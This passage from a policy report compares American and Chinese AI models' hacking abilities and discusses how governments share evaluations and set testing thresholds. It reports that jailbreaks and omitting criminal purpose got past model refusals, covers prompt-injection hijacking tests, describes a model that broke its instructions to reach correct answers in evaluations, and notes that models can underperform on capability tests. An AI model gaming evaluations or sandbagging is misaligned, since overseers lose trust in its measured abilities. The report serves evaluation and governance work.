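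Long attacks also require abilities that have little to do with hacking. The model has to keep track of the passwords it has found, detect when an approach is failing, and follow a plan over millions of tokens. UK AISI says it can't tell from its results whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for that step or because it couldn't sustain the work. The difference matters for forecasts because better agent software might fix poor record-keeping within weeks, but would do less for a model that lacks the skill to carry out the attack.

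Building exploits seems to be a separate weakness. The security company Semgrep tested models on finding a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether users are allowed to see the information they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, and the best Claude model scored 37%. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that the impressive part of Mythos was turning flaws into working exploits at scale, not finding them, and that no open-weight model came close.

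The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain K3's weakness at exploits. If the developer used outputs from the public versions of American models, which have safeguards that block much exploit work, K3's training data would have included plenty of programming but few finished exploits. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

UK AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. A later test by the company Vals found a small gap on whole networks. Across two simulated corporate networks, DeepSeek's model completed an average of 73% of the tasks and OpenAI's best hacking model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2–3 with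 DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Either Chinese models improved quickly at long attacks after July, or Vals's networks were easier than UK AISI's at the points where Chinese models tend to get stuck.

### What the tests found about safeguards

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused to build an exploit when the request was part of an ordinary-looking technical task. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks either. Attackers can apparently avoid these models' refusals by leaving out the criminal purpose.

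GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Against an automated system that continually generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. Resistance to hijacking protects the person using the agent but does not stop that person from misusing it.

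Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the attacks, so an independent repeat would be useful. The exact percentage hardly matters for someone who runs the model privately, since they can remove the refusals.

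### Estimates since August 2026

GLM-5.3 is also the best test so far of whether open-weight models could follow the American jump of April 2026, which UK AISI had warned its July results could not predict. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its security controls, because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models since the halt that Transformer reported in June.

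Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so if GLM-5.3 fully matched it, the lag would be about four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's hacking index to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That would place GLM-5.3 in August where the closed frontier was in January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced.

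Both could be right, because Fasano and colleagues describe one ability that the two models share, without claiming that they are equally good at it, while an index averages over many tests. Epoch AI's own experiment supports Fasano and colleagues' narrower point. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. That is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, but the July tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 had produced no full exploit of a browser component.

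Some of GLM-5.3's scores may be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model completed some multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions to reach correct answers. To catch this, testers have to read the record of what a model did as well as its final answers.

A Chinese model did best in a November test by the Israeli company A Security, which built websites with 14 hidden flaws each that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3, also Chinese, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. That is a difference of one flaw in 14. The company ran each model three times inside its own attack software, and tested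 models from Google, OpenAI and xAI but none from Anthropic. The test is good evidence that Chinese models are competitive at finding ordinary website flaws, but little evidence of which country leads in AI overall.

Estimates of general ability also differ. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger gap in Epoch AI's index than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed over a similar period. Both findings can be true if Chinese developers were catching up in hacking from further behind.

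Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, reached a similar figure in September with a different method. It used METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that each model can complete half the time. Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models reach the same level 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also estimates that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

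That extrapolation may not hold, because closed models have recently been improving faster. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring. Unless Epoch AI rescaled the index in between, the frontier rose by about 15 points in under seven months, roughly twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months, under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

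Mozilla also assumes in its comparison that people use the models through online services. The best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 points below. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips in the configuration Mozilla lists. A criminal who wants to run a model privately, where nobody can monitor it, may therefore be more than four months behind the frontier.

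Bloomberg Intelligence reported the smallest gap. In October it put Chinese models 3% behind, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The figure comes from one public test, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, so the DeepSeek model lost 14% more marks. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and Bloomberg's analyst warned that such rankings shift.

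Much of the disagreement comes from what each tester chose to compare. Bloomberg compared top scores on one test. Mozilla compared open with closed models, as did Edwards and Emberson. CAISI compares Chinese with American models on a set of tests that includes private ones. The date also matters, because an estimate made just before an American release can look out of date a week later. Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025. In hacking, which most of the government tests measure, the best current estimate is that the strongest open-weight model lags by six or seven months, and by less on some narrow skills.

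### What nobody has measured in public

Published comparisons of American and Chinese models almost entirely cover hacking, programming and exam questions. CAISI's biology test measured how often a model answered and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong recipe would therefore look more dangerous on that test than a short, accurate hint. UK AISI says its hacking study doesn't support conclusions about other abilities. Publishing the details of a biological test could help an attacker, but governments could publish the lag in months without the questions or answers, as they already do with private programming tests. Until they do, nobody outside government can say how far Chinese models lag in biology.

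Public comparisons also omit some advanced closed models that companies have not released, so the true gap may exceed four months, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's analysis. For example, Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematics but no score for it. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and Z.ai's two-week delay is a small public example.

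The government comparisons published by CAISI and UK AISI also cover only American and Chinese models. SC Media reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI claims its Fugu Ultra system matches Mythos Preview in engineering, science and reasoning. Fugu Ultra coordinates several models, so a tester would have to find out who developed them before crediting the result to Japan.

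## Pooling results between governments

Very few governments can test frontier models as thoroughly as the American and British institutes do. The others would have to rely on another government's results, and that government would have to decide how much of its work to share. The table lists what it could share, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What a government shares | What a partner gains | What the giver risks |
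|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as token limits and scoring rules | It can repeat a test, or explain why its own result differs | Developers who learn the rules can tune their models to them |
| Test software | It saves months of programming and gets more comparable results | A bug spreads to every partner, and some tools could help attackers |
| Scores | It learns what models can do without testing them | The scores may embarrass a domestic company or show a rival how close it is |
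| Test questions | It can check what the test measures and run it on other models | Questions may leak into training data or reveal dangerous details |
| Access to models | It can form its own judgement | Someone may steal the model or misuse a version without safeguards |

The order is rough, since a score on a classified hacking test can be more sensitive than a hundred school mathematics questions. Sharing one item without the others may also be of little use. For example, a partner who receives a low score but not the token limit can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens.

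### What the institutes already share

The United States and Britain have agreed to share the most. In April 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart signed an agreement to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that both institutes were helping them evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. The two institutes published their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 under both names.

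A larger group began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the American and British institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

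The network has published three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 (multilingual part) | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Whether safeguards work in ten languages |
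| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Not named | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents in nine languages, and hacking |

The first exercise was a trial of the process and used public tests that were already too easy for leading models. Even so, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) found that its three lead institutes got different scores for the same model on the same mathematics test. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while the American result was 96.4%. The teams compared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which lowered its measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.8%.

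The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time a bug wasn't the cause. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. Each score was correct for its own set-up. But the scores for this one model differed by more than nine points, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were seven points apart on CAISI's main software test. Governments that pooled raw scores could easily mistake the effect of different prompts for a difference between countries' models.

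*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Most of the results came from a single run.

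The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest so far. Some of its results show how a score alone can mislead a government. Models sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English when an attacker had hidden instructions in a file. The Canadian team concluded that this was because the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, including harmful ones, and that they would probably become less safe as their Farsi improved.

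In the hacking part, the instructions for one task gave the wrong name for the file the model had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". That mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. The final report also has inconsistencies. The Canadian chapter gives one model's overall English pass rate as 57.1%, and the French chapter gives it as 60%, perhaps because the teams averaged the tasks differently. Another chapter reports that Model E's scores fell by 39% when testers made its output more random, but the summary says that Model F was sensitive to this change and Model E was hardly affected.

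### Taking part without running the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each institute did in the three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia also ran its own tests in the last two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them.

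Kenya contributed substantially to the third exercise. Its researchers wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and translated and checked material in Kiswahili. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative.

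Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with fairness, and they want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. Their findings also matter for whether a shared baseline would be credible. If ten governments sign a report but only one ran the models in most of the languages, the results for those languages are still one government's measurements.

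The institutes learned a lot about method from the exercises but did not produce a baseline. The later reports do not identify which model got which score, and none of the three reports compares American models with Chinese ones. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after July 2025.

Since then the network has mostly written guidance. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and its first full guide in July. The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), gives a sensible way to handle the problem with the reading test. Testers should always score answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently to find the best it can do, and they should record every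 change they make. If the institutes had followed this in 2024, they would still have got three scores, but with an explanation for each.

The guide does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people do something, so it leaves out the simulated network attacks that provide some of the best evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

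### Who tests American models first

Britain can easily lose access to American models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee in writing that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

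On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

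News reports differ on what the White House wanted to protect. Business Standard writes that the White House wanted to make sure the models were secure. CNA refers to "US systems", which could also mean American computer networks. If it does, American defenders would get time to fix their own software before an ally learned what the model could break into. That would benefit the United States, but British hospitals and banks run much of the same software.

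The White House reversed its position within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, says American developers can again give UK AISI early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced on 12 October that Britain would keep its access. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It is unclear whether American agencies still test first.

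Testing American models after American agencies do would harm a British baseline little if the wait were short. Losing access to those models would do more harm, because it would distort the comparison between countries. In September, UK AISI could download the latest Chinese open-weight models but could not test Mythos 5.1, so a baseline built from what it could test would have made the American lead look smaller than it was. A fixed time limit would address both governments' concerns. American agencies might have ten working days with each new model, after which the developer could give it to Britain even if the agencies had not finished.

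### Secret tests and public results

Two governments with the same access still have to decide what to make public. If they publish their questions, models may be trained on the answers, which can greatly inflate scores. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a 100-question test without having seen the answers, but has memorized the answers to half of them. It will get those 50 right and solve 20 of the other 50, for a score of 70. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to consider keeping questions or answers private.

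Only officials with clearance can see a classified score, so it can't convince anyone else or become common knowledge between governments or among rival developers. Britain often doesn't even reveal which models it has tested. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies had given UK AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Silence may make developers more willing to cooperate, but it leaves other governments unsure what Britain knows.

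Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous material such as questions about weapons, hacking datasets and effective jailbreaks. This is sensible as a general rule, but a government that distrusts the tester will still want some reason to believe the score.

The simplest arrangement is to publish scores from a private test, as CAISI does with its programming test. Keeping the questions private makes them useful for longer, and everyone sees the same scores. But readers have to trust the tester's choice of questions. The scores also reveal something about the test if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep whichever does best, so testers have to limit the number of attempts.

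Two governments could go further and exchange sealed tests. Each would write its own questions and send the other a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had rewritten the test after seeing the results. After both had tested the same models, each could ask to inspect a random sample of the other's questions. If 20 of 200 questions were unfair or broken, a random sample of 20 would include at least one about 89% of the time.

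After an inspection, however, each government would have to retire the questions it had shown, because the other might pass them to its own developers. For biological weapons, showing even 20 questions could reveal too much. Sealed exchange therefore suits programming and ordinary hacking tasks better than the most dangerous subjects.

A third option is for a second government to repeat the test. The mathematics test in the 2024 exercise is good evidence that this works, since Singapore's error was found only because two other institutes had run the same test and all three shared their logs. A repeated result persuades more people when the second government would have preferred a different one. Chinese officials have little reason to be persuaded when Britain confirms an American finding that Chinese models are behind, but they would find it hard to dismiss the same finding from a Chinese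 institute.

### What Chinese and Western testers could compare

China has several bodies that could do such work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, as one candidate for a national AI safety institute. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk assessment of American and Chinese models in July 2025. The laboratory found that none had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most had passed a lower warning level for biological and chemical risks.

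*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the most recent Chinese-led report, is international. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The contributors include staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and several Western safety organisations.

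Many of Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's recommendations would be familiar to UK AISI. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and set thresholds in advance. They also call for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Their chart of AI progress uses data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which Western analysts also use. However, they leave out military AI and state that the report does not represent any country's position. The report shows that Chinese experts and companies are willing to discuss shared evaluation, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

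Governments could make a first comparison without sharing any secrets. Testers in Beijing and London could download the same five open-weight models, run the same public mathematics and programming tests, and see whether they got the same scores. If the scores didn't match, they could look for the kinds of differences that the 2024 exercise found.

The five models could then serve as reference points for more sensitive subjects. Each institute would run its own private hacking test on all five and on a new model, and report only which of the five the new model most resembled. If the institute in London placed it near the strongest and the one in Beijing placed it near the weakest, they would know that they disagreed and could compare token limits and agent software without exchanging exploits. They might find that one test was poor, or that the two tests measured different kinds of hacking.

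This would work less well for closed models. A Chinese institute would need permission to examine an unreleased American model, and the United States was recently reluctant to share one even with Britain. For now, a comparison with China would mostly cover open-weight models.

### Shared summaries and an international body

Governments can also share an assessment of the evidence without sharing test results. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research on what AI systems can do and how they could cause harm. About 30 countries, including China, nominated advisers for its first full edition, published in January 2025. The report gives officials a common starting point, but it includes no new tests of models, so it can't fill gaps in the published research.

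The United Nations has a similar body, the 40-member Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first assessment in July 2026. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the panel with the testing institutes so that they can decide together what to measure (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). That would give countries without an institute some influence over the choice of tests.

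Belfield proposes a far more ambitious plan with four institutions. Governments would first regulate AI developers at home, reviewing their plans before large training runs and eventually deciding whether to allow a release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonize these national systems and monitor whether countries complied. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could train the most powerful models in a joint public-private project.

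Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages, from the first evaluations by the institutes and their network to, much later, inspections of data centres. The network has completed only the early stages, and its recent turn towards guidance does not bring inspections any closer. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Either would weaken control over chips more than it would weaken shared testing, because testing measures what a model can do however its developer trained it.

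In CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds suggests something closer to a baseline. He thinks agreed benchmarks for military AI could work like Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the procedures for avoiding escalation that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on while remaining rivals. Experts from several countries might test, for example, whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends to recommend escalation, or whether an early-warning system is reliable.

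Reynolds also gives two reasons governments might refuse. A state will not want to be embarrassed by a poor result and may want to hide a good one. Both motives apply to civilian models too, though less to open-weight ones. Reynolds's approach has an advantage for reliability tests, because neither side gains if the other's early-warning system raises a false alarm.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October 2026 for an international body with a different job. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually be made public, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The register would complement test scores by recording what models had done outside the laboratory.

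Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, one of several broader declarations governments made that autumn. Neither the United States nor China has signed. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts would add to what governments know, but the testing would add little to a baseline unless the signatories agreed on the tests.

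Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The framework would include many more countries than the testing network does, but so far it is only a request, and governments have not decided what the overseers would measure.

Britain's plan comes closer to shared measurement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 30 November his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would include disclosure of risks and incidents as well as independent checks. If those checks used common tests and reported their settings, they could provide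 much of a baseline. The G20 includes the United States and China, but President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Britain may therefore find it easier to get governments to agree on how to report test results than on what to do about them.

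## Choosing the threshold above which a model must be tested

Governments that report test results in the same way still have to decide which results should trigger mandatory testing. They need a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a rule that applies more scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a set value. American regulators, for example, watch banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely than smaller ones.

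The threshold for AI models could be based on the computing power used in training, the model's measured ability, its distance from the leading models, or the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download. The number of users and the size of the company would be poor measures. The number of users is known only after release, and small companies can build very capable models, as Bommasani and colleagues point out with the example of DeepSeek.

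### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. For many large language models it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Developers can also multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second run for 60 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 4 × 10^25 operations.

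Both examples are above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", but below 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded. California and New York have put the 10^26 figure into state law (Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, 2026). Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The state's heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

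The main advantage of using compute is that developers plan their chip use before training starts, so the EU can require them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test. Compute is also harder to disguise than ability. A model can underperform on a hacking test, but this does not change how much compute was used to train it, and the company that runs the data centre may be able to check the developer's figure.

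Compute is a poor measure of danger, however, and the counting rules leave gaps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates with a margin of error of 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. They also let a developer that distills one model into another leave out the compute used to train the first, or "parent", model. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model that it never releases, then use 2 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's outputs. The small model may have much of the large one's ability but would fall well below the threshold. The company would have to count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data it discarded, but that is usually much less than the compute used to train the parent.

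*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes research by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use much more computation when the model is running. Careful counting rules can cover some of these methods. California counts fine-tuning, and the EU counts the training behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. But no training threshold can count computation that happens after training. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts or reasoning for longer. The hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured, but the token budget experiments described earlier show that the effect is real.

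Specialised models can fall much further below the threshold. NTIA noted in 2024 that some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. By the formula above, a tool with 300 million parameters and a trillion tokens of training data would take about 1.8 × 10^21 operations to train, less than a five-thousandth of the EU threshold.

Compute thresholds also cover a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Sexton, using figures from Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025, while only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. By 2030, 357 models are projected to have passed 10^25 and 239 to have passed 10^26, so California's higher threshold of 10^26 only delays the problem.

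For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best, if governments use it at all, as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. EU law already partly works this way. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one that officials should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply benchmark results or forecasts as evidence. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, a power that Sexton says the California and New York laws lack.

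Governments also have to keep the threshold up to date. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, but the consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets it at 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

### A fixed level of ability

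A government worried about cyberattacks could simply require outside testing for any model above a certain level of hacking ability. The American "covered frontier model" designation uses a classified threshold of this kind. Other fields have similar rules. For example, the United States limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, regardless of how many toys containing lead are already on sale.

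To apply such a rule, testers run the model on a set of tasks and compare its score with the threshold. The threshold should correspond to a harmful capability, such as being able to break into a typical hospital network without help. It also has to represent the same level of capability over time. If a law defined it only as "1020 points", that level could change whenever CAISI refitted the scores. It would be safer to define the threshold by a frozen set of tasks, or by an open-weight model that testers can run again years later.

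A fixed capability threshold is tied directly to the danger, but it catches only the dangers that somebody tests for. It can also miss a dangerous model if testers elicit its abilities poorly or the model underperforms. The developer may not know until late in training whether the rule applies, which makes it hard to plan a release. Bommasani and colleagues add that people must agree on how to measure an ability before they can enforce a limit on it. They also warn, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

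### Distance from the leading models

Other definitions compare a model with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits for companies whose general-purpose systems are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar rule for membership. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum made its definition broad to let in more companies that could contribute to its work.

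A one-year rule would cover models far weaker than the leading one. On CAISI's overall scale, the American frontier stood at about 800 points in August 2025 and 1260 in April 2026. If it gained 33 points a month before August, it was at roughly 670 in April 2025. In April 2026, the rule would therefore have covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800, and the small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini, at 749. The leading model's odds of solving a given task would have been about 30 times those of a model at the threshold.

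The width of that band depends on the speed of progress. If the frontier gained only 10 points a month, it would advance 120 points in a year instead of almost 600. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems covered and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. The effect of a slowdown might not last, because developers behind the frontier would have time to catch up and enter the band.

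The two definitions also treat restricted models differently. A model that its developer offers only to selected partners could set the state of the art under Brundage and colleagues' definition, but it would not raise the Forum's bar because it would never be widely deployed.

Neither definition depends on whether a model is dangerous, so both cover a harmless model at the frontier but miss a dangerous one 13 months behind. A specialised model may also score too low on general benchmarks to qualify. Brundage and colleagues accept this and suggest several thresholds, some based on particular risks, so that a model would qualify by meeting any one of them.

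### Risk beyond what is freely available

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Suppose criminals who use the best free model succeed in 20 of every 100 attacks on small companies. A new model that raises this to 22 adds little risk, but one that raises it to 60 adds a lot. NTIA applied this idea to open weights and said officials should consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

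Nobody can measure the number of future crimes directly, so a practical rule would use a gap in scores. For instance, it might require testing for any model that scores more than 100 points higher in hacking than the best downloadable model, whose score would come from the capability baseline.

A new model can add risk even if it scores the same as a freely available one, because it may be much cheaper to run or easy enough for a beginner to use. But a closed model adds less risk than its score suggests if the developer monitors customers and blocks abuse.

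A margin measured from the newest open-weight model can also miss steady growth. If each new open-weight model scores 60 points above the last, none exceeds the 100-point margin, so none is tested. After ten releases the score has risen by 600 points, which multiplies the odds of success by about 30.

### Three models under four rules

Three invented models show how much the choice of rule matters. The generalist is a large model with broad abilities but only moderate hacking skill. The specialist is a small model that its developer trained to attack software. The follower is a mid-sized domestic model that hacks exactly as well as the best foreign open-weight model, which scores 1050. The leading model has a general score of 1260, and the frontier a year ago was at 670.

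| | Generalist | Specialist | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 |
| General score | 1100 | 400 | 900 |
| Hacking score | 950 | 1200 | 1050 |
| **Compute:** above 10^25 | Test | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Fixed level:** hacking score of 1020 or more | Exempt | Test | Test |
| **Distance:** no more than a year behind | Test | Exempt | Test |
| **Marginal risk:** more than 100 points above the best free model in hacking | Exempt | Test | Exempt |

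No rule covers all three models, and each rule covers a different set. The compute rule would cover none of them if its threshold were 10^26, as in California.

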